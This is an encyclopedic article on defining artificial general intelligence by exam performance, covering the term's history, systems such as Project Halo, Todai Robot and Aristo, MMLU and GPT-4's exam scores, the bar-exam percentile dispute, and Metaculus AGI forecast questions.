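# Defining artificial general intelligence as broad competence on school-level tasks

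## What it means to define AGI by a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with general competence at a human level, unlike narrow AI, which handles one kind of problem, such as chess or medical diagnosis. Researchers disagree about how general the competence has to be and which humans set the level. One way to settle both points is to test a single system on the subjects that schools and professions examine, then compare its scores with people's. Researchers could then check whether AGI has arrived, but only after making some decisions that seem minor and matter a great deal.

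### Where the term came from

The earliest reported use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and automated armies would set off an arms race between states. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He cared whether such systems could replace people in their jobs, and did not require them to be conscious.

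AI researcher Ben Goertzel did not know of Gubrud's paper when, in about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for a book on approaches to AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. The working title was "Real AI". Goertzel said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that he dropped it because narrow AI is real AI too. Shane Legg, later a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005 in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007. He had reservations about the new name too, pointing out that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

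The term AGI caught on partly because some researchers were unhappy with the direction of their field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that some researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s thought AI had narrowed to single tasks, such as playing chess, in which the program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. They wanted to return to building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term less fondly, as a way of dividing colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although many of the "narrow" projects later helped the field advance.

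The meaning of AGI has changed since then. By Mitchell's account, robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A written exam fits this last definition, but it would have seemed an odd test of what Gubrud had in mind.

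There is still no agreed definition of AGI. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Two weeks later, Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

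### Operational definitions, conditions and evidence

An operational definition specifies the procedure and the result that decide whether a term applies. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, whose laboratory reached pressures so high that all the known gauges broke down, and who wondered how to say what those pressures were. His main example was length. A ruler can measure a table, but measuring the distance to the moon requires timing a beam of light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman concluded in 1927 that two sets of operations define two concepts, and that scientists may use one name for both only if the results agree wherever both procedures apply.

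Tests for AGI meet that last condition poorly, since they give different results for the same systems. Philosophers now mostly regard Bridgman's doctrine as extreme and outmoded. But an operational definition can be useful for a bet, a contract or a forecast without anyone accepting the doctrine as a theory of meaning.

Passing a set of exams is a necessary condition for AGI if no system that fails them is AGI, and a sufficient condition if every system that passes them is AGI. If passing only makes it more likely that a system is AGI, then it is evidence. An operational definition of AGI stipulates that passing is both necessary and sufficient.

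Philosophers have worked through these options for the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine try to pass for a human in conversation. Ned Block objected that passing is not logically sufficient for intelligence. He imagined a creature, "Blockhead", with a stored response for every possible input. Blockhead would pass, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. One reply is that Blockhead could not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a calculation that a table of responses covering fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 nodes, far too many to fit in the observable universe.

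That reply does not apply to a school exam, because the answers to one chemistry exam fit on a sheet of paper. If a system's training data contained the questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination, a high mark may show only that the system has stored the answers. Mitchell worries in Scientific American that tests such as the SAT and the bar exam do not distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly.

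It may be better to treat a pass as evidence than as a definition. James Moor defends the Turing test this way, as an inductive test and not an operational definition. The strength of the evidence then depends on how long the questioning lasts, how expert the questioners are and how many separate runs the machine passes. Similarly, passing many fresh exam papers is much stronger evidence than passing one old paper.

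A defender of the exam definition can reply that AGI simply is passing the exams, so a pass isn't evidence of some further ability. This position is consistent, but it removes most of the reasons to care whether a system is AGI, because people who ask about AGI usually want to know what a system can do outside exams. The dispute then becomes one about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure.

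### The general form and its five choices

Definitions of this family share one form. A system $x$ is AGI if and only if

$$s_d(x, c) \ge p_d(G) \quad \text{for every } d \in D.$$

Here $D$ is a list of domains, each a subject or ability with its own test. The term $s_d(x, c)$ is the system's score in domain $d$ under conditions $c$, which cover the tools, time and number of attempts the system is allowed. The pass mark $p_d(G)$ comes from the performance of a reference group $G$, such as average adults, professionals or, in one prominent definition, well-educated adults.

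Anyone who writes such a definition has to choose the domains, the tasks that represent each one, the pass mark, the test conditions, and the rule that combines the results into one verdict. Requiring a pass in every domain is only one possible rule. Published proposals often leave some of these choices unspecified. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems on a scale that runs up to "Superhuman" AGI. Scientific American points out that they did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human level for comparison.

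Much depends on these unspecified details. In an invented example, a system takes final-year school exams in five subjects, once each and without tools.

| Subject | System | Average student | Top students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 91 | 58 | 85 |
| Chemistry | 83 | 61 | 80 |
| History | 86 | 63 | 82 |
| French | 88 | 65 | 84 |
| Geography | 55 | 60 | 78 |
| Mean | 80.6 | 61.4 | 81.8 |

Suppose the definition requires the system to match the average student in every subject. The system falls five marks short in geography, so it is not AGI. If the definition instead compares mean scores, the system is AGI by a wide margin, with 80.6 against the average student's 61.4. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists a real proposal that is more lenient than requiring success in every task. The cognitive scientist Gary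 Marcus proposed that a single system succeed in at least three of five tasks.

The other four choices can do the same. If the test still compares means but uses top students as the reference group, the system fails again, 80.6 to 81.8. The choice of tasks matters under the original rule. If the geography mark of 55 is the mean of 80 on essays and 30 on map-reading, an examiner who sets only essays will report a pass in all five subjects. Dropping geography from the list also turns the fail into a pass. Changing the conditions so that the system can sit each paper three times and keep its best mark might do so too.

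Conditions make a large difference on real tests too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with one harness (the software that connects a model to its task) and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated by the higher score only. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, added that saturating it would not prove AGI.

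The invented system has a jagged profile, with high marks in most subjects and a low mark in one. If a system must pass every subject, its lowest mark determines the result, but if the marks are averaged, high marks in mathematics can make up for low ones in geography. Which rule is better depends on the use. Someone who needs a system that can take over any of the five subjects at short notice should want the rule that requires a pass in every subject.

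### What the marks leave out

The five papers are school-level tasks, the kind set in secondary schools and first-year university courses. Breadth is the number of domains in which a system reaches the pass mark, here four out of five. Depth is how difficult or complete the system's work can be within one domain. A mark of 91 in school mathematics does not show whether the system could prove a new theorem. A system can have either one without the other. Pocket calculators, as Musser notes, are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

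A system is robust if it performs equally well when someone alters a task in ways that should not matter. If its mark drops from 91 to 70 when the examiner changes the names and numbers in the mathematics paper, it is not robust.

Reliability means succeeding every time, or nearly so, when a task is repeated or has many steps. A system could score the 83 in chemistry by always answering the same 83% of questions correctly, or by having an 83% chance of answering any given question correctly each time it is asked. The expected mark is the same, but users can learn which questions to avoid only with the first system, because the second can fail on any question.

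Transfer means using what was learned in one domain to do better in another, as when extra practice in mathematics raises a system's chemistry mark without any new chemistry. The table cannot show transfer, because a system that had learned the five subjects separately could produce the same marks.

### Other definitions, and the case for dropping the goal

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No set of school exams could show that a system meets this definition. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also lists definitions based only on results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. The AI researcher François Chollet focuses instead on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high mark after enormous amounts of practice counts for little.

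Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the disagreement. They want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal because, in their view, talk of AGI makes it harder to choose good goals. People who use the term think they agree when they do not. Vague targets lead to claims that no experiment could refute. Machine learning uses at least eight notions of "generality", but papers appeal to it without defining it, which postpones the question of which kind is worth having. Money and reputation go to whoever tops a popular benchmark, whether or not its tasks resemble any real use. They recommend replacing the single goal with many specific ones, and giving other disciplines, users and the people affected by the technology a larger role in choosing them.

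They reject the general reply that better accounts of AGI would avoid the problems. An exam-based definition is one version of that reply, and it might seem to meet the complaint because it is about as specific as a definition of AGI can be. But AGI usually appeals as a goal because it promises a single unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals at once. The word also carries hopes and fears that a careful definition does not remove. They concede that they cannot rule out an effort that keeps AGI as a goal and mitigates the problems.

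Their argument is stronger against using AGI as a research goal than against using it as a label for a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this distinction for the Turing test, separating whether the test is a useful goal for research from what to conclude about a machine that passes it. A list of exams could be a poor research goal because developers would train their systems for those exams, but a pass could still show that a forecast was correct if the forecast had specified the exams in advance.

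## School and professional exams as tests of machines

Schools and professional bodies have already chosen the subjects, written the questions, and set the time limits and pass marks for their exams. Anyone defining AGI by exam performance only has to pick the exams and decide how to combine the results. AI researchers began giving machines such exams long before any machine could read the questions unaided.

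### Why researchers chose exams

A good benchmark should test a variety of abilities and be easy to measure, easy to understand and hard to game. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues argue in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) that standardised tests meet many of these requirements, although they are not a full test of machine intelligence. They add that language-processing researchers had mostly measured progress with tests they had made themselves. People outside the field wrote the school science exams, and wrote them for children.

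Exams also come with human scores, though not always in enough detail to rank a machine among students. In *The impact of A.I. on education*, Arai and Matsuzaki (2014) ranked their system among Japanese students using mock papers from a preparatory school, because the official exam centre published only average scores. An average shows whether a machine beat the typical student, but working out how many students it beat requires the whole distribution.

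Arai and Matsuzaki concede that critics have always faulted entrance exams for measuring knowledge and skills in specific fields rather than generic ability. They reply that the public accepts exams as a measure of what students have achieved, and that employers treat the results as a signal of a worker's value. This is a reasonable defence of exams for people, but it applies less clearly to machines, because an employer who hires a good chemistry student also gets many ordinary human abilities that chemistry exams don't test.

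### Systems built for a particular exam

In the early 2000s Vulcan, the company of Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen, sponsored Project Halo, whose long-term aim was a "Digital Aristotle" that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and answer new questions about it. For the pilot, Vulcan gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The pages covered part of the syllabus for Advanced Placement (AP), an American programme of first-year university courses and exams for school pupils. The teams wrote the facts and rules by hand in formal languages, and their programs deduced answers from them.

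The exam had 100 new questions, half multiple choice and half requiring longer answers. Three chemistry professors marked each answer for correctness and, separately, for the quality of the explanation. Most of the markers gave all three systems more than 40% for correctness. That was comparable to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, where the human average was 2.82.

The systems had a lot of help. Vulcan preferred chemistry to physics partly because physics would have required the systems to understand diagrams. The teams also spent two weeks translating the questions from English into their systems' formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations had not added or lost information. Each team's work cost roughly $10,000 per page of textbook.

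All three systems failed a question about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. The first is the number of oxygen atoms in a molecule, and the second is the number of molecules. The systems contained the relevant knowledge but had no method for comparing the two uses, a comparison that a human candidate with the same mark would probably find easy. Vulcan's next system, AURA, was meant to reduce the dependence on specialist engineers. According to *Project Halo Update*, it let experts in physics, chemistry and biology write the knowledge base themselves.

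Japan's National Institute of Informatics took on a much broader exam in 2011, when it began the Todai Robot Project. The goal was a program that could get into the University of Tokyo, commonly called Todai. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives the founding aim as reunifying AI research, which had splintered since the 1980s. Noriko Arai, who led the project, explains in *The Limits of AI* that she also wanted to find out what AI could not do.

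Applicants to Todai first take a national multiple-choice test in seven subjects. They need about 80% to go on to the university's own written exam in four subjects. Few questions in the national test were simple requests for facts. Fill-in-the-blank questions, which suited the search methods of the time, made up less than 10%. In social studies, more than 75% were true-or-false questions, and a program had to work out whether a statement followed from the textbook. For example, if Yasunari Kawabata won the Nobel Prize for his novel *Snow Country*, then he wrote *Snow Country*. People make that inference easily, but the best system in an international trial on such history questions got only 57% right.

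In 2013 the project's systems took mock versions of the national test, after people had marked up the structure of the papers for them. Japanese schools report results as T-scores, where the average is 50 and a standard deviation is ten points. The systems scored 56.1 in Japanese history, 55.2 in world history and 51.9 in the first of two mathematics papers. They scored below average in the other four papers, and their lowest score was 41.0 in English. Their total was 387 out of 900, while students averaged 459.5.

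The result was far too low for Todai, but the preparatory school that supplied the papers judged it good enough for 404 of Japan's 744 private universities. So a machine could already pass a university entrance exam in 2013, but only for some universities.

The program's scores kept rising. Fujitsu (2016), whose laboratory worked on the project, reported T-scores of 76.2 on a mock of Todai's own mathematics exam and 59.0 on a mock of the national physics paper. Overall, the program scored just over 57, placing it in the top 20% of final-year students. The team then gave up on getting it into Todai. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

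Her diagnosis was right about the methods of 2016, but those methods did not last. The National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports that in 2019 the telecoms company NTT, another participant, scored 185 out of 200 on the national English paper. The systems of 2013 had scored 52.

The same change is easier to follow in Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen also founded. Its developers started in 2014 with school science, and the first version scored well below 50% even on multiple-choice questions for nine- and ten-year-olds. By 2019 Aristo correctly answered 91.6% of its 119 test questions from New York's 8th-grade science exam, for pupils aged about 13, and more than 83% of those from the 12th-grade exam at the end of high school. It worked from the examiners' original wording.

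Aristo combined eight solvers, some of which searched a large body of text or reasoned over stored facts. By the end, the solvers built on language models dominated its results. These models had learned from general text and then received further training on exam questions. This worked far better than writing down scientific knowledge for machines, as earlier teams had spent years doing.

However, the 91.6% score covered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the 8th-grade exam. Clark and colleagues also excluded questions requiring written answers, most of which involved a diagram. New York awards a distinction for 85%, but it calculates that mark from the whole exam and laboratory work. The answer options also contain some clues. A version of Aristo given only the options chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

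Goertzel, whose search for a book title helped establish the term AGI, proposed a test in 2012 that would leave out much less than an exam does. A robot would enrol at a university, take classes as human students do, and earn a degree. It would have to follow lectures, write essays, do laboratory work and learn new material over several years. This breadth makes the test attractive but also impractical. One attempt would take years and produce a single pass or fail, so developers could not use it to compare one month's system with the next. An online degree would be easier to arrange but would remove most of the need for a robot.

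### Fifty-seven subjects in one benchmark

Some researchers wanted a score they could compute quickly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing exam. Some subjects appear at several levels. High school psychology has questions like those on the AP exam, while professional psychology draws on practice questions for a professional licence.

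MMLU has no diagrams or essay questions. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because researchers had no standard way of marking free-text answers. The main reported score is usually an average over all the questions.

The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, and it did especially poorly in subjects that required calculation. GPT-3 could complete the list of steps in the order of operations, starting with parentheses, but then continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

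Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5% on the benchmark. The estimate for experts is 89.8%, based on the 95th-percentile candidate's score in each exam where that score was available and on educated guesses elsewhere.

The higher figure does not describe any actual person, since someone near the top in medicine is unlikely to be near the top in law and 55 other subjects as well. The lower figure also works badly as a pass mark. GPT-3 had already beaten it in 2020, so it would have counted as an AGI under a definition that compared average MMLU scores with those of unspecialised people, which hardly anyone would accept. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the benchmark to be an "enduring and informative goalpost", but GPT-4 scored 86.4% less than three years later.

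### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did more than any earlier publication to make exams a public measure of AI. OpenAI gave a single model, GPT-4, more than 30 exams with multiple-choice and written questions, including images where a question needed them. It did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. A minority of the questions were in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two results.

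A selection shows both the high marks and the low ones:

| Exam | GPT-4's score | Percentile among test takers |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 169 / 170 | about 99th |
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 298 / 400 | about 90th |
| SAT Math (university admission) | 700 / 800 | about 89th |
| AP Biology | 5 / 5 | 85th–100th |
| AP Chemistry | 4 / 5 | 71st–88th |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | about 54th |
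| AP Calculus BC | 4 / 5 | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating 392 | below 5th |

The AP percentiles are ranges because thousands of candidates share each grade. About 15% of biology candidates get a 5, so a candidate with a 5 could be anywhere from the 85th percentile up.

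GPT-4 took 15 AP exams and got nine 5s, four 4s and two 2s. Both 2s were in English exams that ask for essays about texts, and GPT-4 did no better on them than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. If a 3 counts as a pass, GPT-4 passed 13 of the 15 subjects, which is enough under a rule that averages the grades but not under one that requires a pass in every subject. On the AMC 10, a high school mathematics competition, it scored about what a candidate would get by guessing every answer.

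By the standards of the earlier programmes this was still a remarkable set of results. Project Halo's teams had worked for months to get the equivalent of a 3 on part of the chemistry syllabus, and GPT-4 got a 4 on the exam as a by-product of general training. It also answered 96.3% of the harder questions in the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a collection of grade-school science questions on which the Allen Institute had tested Aristo. (This benchmark shares the abbreviation ARC with Chollet's puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI but is otherwise unrelated.)

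### One bar exam score and four percentiles

The bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, attracted the most attention. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had beaten nine out of ten candidates, while GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom tenth. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace GPT-4's percentile. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The closest match he found was an unofficial conversion of scores to percentiles, based on the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam.

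Most people who take the February exam have already failed in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time ones. Repeaters score much lower, so a given mark looks better in February. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score and changed only the people he compared it with:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
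| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows use published Illinois charts. For the others Martínez had to estimate the distribution. He assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve around the official average of 287.6, and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. Of every 100 first-time candidates, about 62 then score below GPT-4's 298. About 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and so fail. Removing them leaves 69 who pass, of whom 31 scored below GPT-4, and 31 out of 69 is 45%. (The abstract of his paper gives 48%, but his results table and this calculation agree on 45%.)

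He also questioned the score of 298. When he repeated the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original 75.7%. The essay scores were more doubtful because the lawyers who marked the essays had no official marking scheme and no training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers from Maryland, whose marks were unknown, and at first they knew which essays came from a machine.

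GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% on the multiple-choice part when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given worked examples and a carefully designed prompt. Among July candidates, those scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles.

The researchers who ran the original test reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The lower rows are open to argument because they depend on his statistical assumptions. The February figure is much harder to defend as a comparison with lawyers, or even with typical candidates.

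A score of 298 passes whatever its percentile, so the dispute over percentiles doesn't affect a definition of AGI that requires only a pass on the bar exam. It does matter if the definition requires the system to match the typical qualified lawyer, because the lower percentile estimate puts GPT-4 just below that standard instead of comfortably above it. The phrase "human level on the bar exam" doesn't specify which standard is meant. Martínez also raises a more basic doubt about using the exam at all, because it does not cover the law of any particular state and its multiple-choice questions look little like a lawyer's work.

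### Where the exams stand in 2026

LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, has been testing chatbots on Japanese university entrance exams. In 2024, ChatGPT fell short on the University of Tokyo's exam. In January 2026, it averaged 97% across 15 subjects on the new national entrance test, with full marks in nine. Its lowest score was 90%, in Japanese, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*.

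LifePrompt then gave it the 2026 papers for Todai itself. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) says the test covered the national exam and the university's own papers in humanities and science. In Natural Sciences III, the medical track and the hardest to enter, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550, while the best human applicant scored 453. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* adds that ChatGPT had a perfect score in mathematics and also beat the top applicants to Kyoto University.

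These results come from press reports and were produced by LifePrompt, a company that benefits from the publicity. But teachers from Kawaijuku, a large chain of preparatory schools, marked the answers. The exams were also new, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the solutions. Arai's team had abandoned the same goal less than ten years earlier.

A machine can beat every human candidate on an exam without saturating it. The national test is largely saturated, at least in the nine subjects where ChatGPT lost no marks. In Todai's humanities exam, however, Tokyo Weekender reports a score of 452 out of 550, which beats the best human score of 434 but still falls short of full marks by almost a fifth. Since the best human also fell well short, teachers may rarely give full marks for an essay, whoever wrote it. Essays may also remain hard for machines, as they were for GPT-4 in AP English.

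Leading models have little room left to improve on MMLU. By 2025 they scored above 90%, higher than the estimated score for experts. GPT-4 had already answered nearly all of the grade-school science questions correctly in 2023.

These scores have made people less willing to treat exams as a proxy for professional competence. In 2025, David Rein, a computer scientist at METR, said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that passing the bar exam or medical boards offers few guarantees of expert performance in messy, real conditions. He thought such benchmarks were still reasonable for comparing models, but a saturated exam is no longer useful for this. Benchmark makers responded mainly by writing harder questions. Hendrycks helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions from specialists in many fields, and the research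 organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath from problems that take professional mathematicians hours to solve.

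## Exam thresholds in forecasting questions about AGI

In 2020, members of the forecasting site Metaculus included exam score thresholds in two questions about when AGI would arrive. Machines can now reach those scores, which none could in 2020, but both questions are still open. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for the easier question moved sixteen months further away.

### Why a forecast needs a definition

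The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a *State of AI Report* every autumn, in which he makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. The last of the nine predictions in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it, since the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions.

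The computer scientist Carlini complains that people with confident opinions about AI usually phrase them too vaguely to refute, for example by saying that AI will be "as smart as PhDs". A prediction that a system will pass Berkeley's PhD qualifying exam is specific enough to refute.

Metaculus specifies in advance which outcomes count. Its community prediction is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Users are therefore forecasting the listed conditions, which may be quite far from what they mean by AGI.

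### The "weakly general" question

The easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January 2020. Its author is a user listed as Anthony. The original wording, under the title Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet. The system must be able to:

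- pass a Turing test, and do so reliably, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that pass as human in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading;
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
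- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A single unified system has to do all of this, which rules out a bundle of specialised programs under one name. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what is happening while it plays the game.

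Only the SAT condition involves a school exam. GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023, well above the 600 needed for the 75th percentile in 2016, but the limit on SAT papers in the training data is harder to check. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, which probably includes many more than ten SAT papers, and they rarely publish the contents. A strict judge could therefore refuse to count GPT-4's score, and nobody outside OpenAI could prove that the model met the limit.

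The Winograd condition appears to be met or nearly met. It tests whether a system can identify what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to know that large objects don't fit into small ones. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 on WinoGrande, one version of the challenge, and much better models probably score at least 90%.

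It is harder to judge whether models have met the conversation criterion. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute text chats. This is good evidence that a model can pass a short test, but whether it can reliably pass a Loebner-type test depends on how long and how hard the judges question it.

The remaining requirement is the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to do many things in the right order before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score has little to learn from at first. Researchers once seemed likely to solve this problem soon. When Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) closed to forecasts in August 2018, the estimate was June 2019.

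The weak question requires one system that can both learn Atari games and take the SAT, so a program built only to learn Atari games would not qualify. It is unclear whether a chatbot that wrote and trained a separate game-playing program would qualify, because some judges would call that a unified system using a tool and others would call it two systems.

A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes of learning. In December 2024 the median forecast was July 2025. In November 2025 the question was still open, and the median had moved to April 2026.

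### The "first general AI system" question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020 and sets a higher bar. An earlier version of its conditions survives in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the question on a prediction market that uses play money. At least some humans can meet each condition. The system must be able to:

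- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robot hardware and written instructions;
- score at least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer to each.

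Here too, one unified system has to meet every condition.

The MMLU condition has since become easier to meet. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records that by March 2026 the condition required only a 90% average, without the 75% minimum in each subject. One weak subject therefore no longer rules a system out, and the leading models' averages are high enough to meet the current condition.

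Yet a separate question about MMLU alone, Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), stayed open. On 26 August 2025 its median forecast was 18 August, which had already passed. By November, forecasters had moved the median to January 2026. Either the question requires more than a 90% average, or its criteria had been met and nobody had resolved it yet.

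The evidence on programming is old. Another Metaculus question tracks the best scores on the easier APPS problems from 2022 to 2025. The best score rose from 7.08% to 54.5% over the first two years, and in January 2025 forecasters expected 73.4% for 2024 and 84.2% for 2025. Both forecasts are below 90%, even though these problems are easier than the interview-level ones. Current systems might well pass the interview-level problems, but somebody has to run the test and publish the result.

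No public demonstration appears to meet the model-car condition or the two-hour conversation condition. The model-car condition is the only one in either question that requires a robot, and even a perfect exam score is no evidence that a system can control a robot.

The question can also close without a full demonstration. The developers can state confidently and credibly that their system can meet the conditions, or the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. A company's announcement that AGI has arrived would not be enough unless it covered these conditions.

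### Why passing the exams need not bring the date closer

Let $T_i$ be the date on which some system first meets condition $i$, and let $T$ be the date on which a single system meets all of them. Then

$$T \ge \max(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n).$$

Suppose machines pass the exams in 2023 and a robot first assembles the car in 2031. The question cannot resolve by demonstration before 2031, and passing the exams two years earlier would not change that. The requirement that a single system do both may delay resolution further, since the system that assembles the car might not be the one that passed the exams.

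The same reasoning applies to probabilities, because all the conditions together can be no more likely than the least likely one:

$$P(T \le t) \le \min_i P(T_i \le t).$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks two conditions remain unmet and gives each a 50% chance of being met by the end of 2028. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting both by then is 25%. If the same advances would deliver both, the chance could be as high as 50%. The median date for the whole question can therefore be later than the median date for any single condition.

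When a system passes an exam, the forecast date moves closer if forecasters had doubted that this would happen. Someone who gave the exam condition an 80% chance and an independent game condition a 50% chance should then raise the probability of meeting both from 40% to 50%. After that, better exam marks affect the forecast only if they are evidence that the other conditions are also closer to being met.

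### How the dates moved

The medians for the two questions have not always moved in the same direction:

| When people made the forecasts | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
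| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The two August 2025 figures come from different days, the 31st for the weak question and the 9th for the strong one.

In autumn 2025 both dates moved later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributes this to a general loss of confidence. AI companies had hoped that training models on maths and coding, where a computer can check the answers, would also make them good at messier tasks such as booking a flight, but this mostly didn't happen. Much of the improvement in reasoning models had also come from giving them longer to think, and there weren't enough chips to keep extending that time at the same rate. Wiblin says he isn't very confident in this explanation.

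It also doesn't explain why, between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for the strong question moved eight months earlier while the date for the weak question moved ten months later. A change of mood about AI in general should have moved both dates in the same direction.

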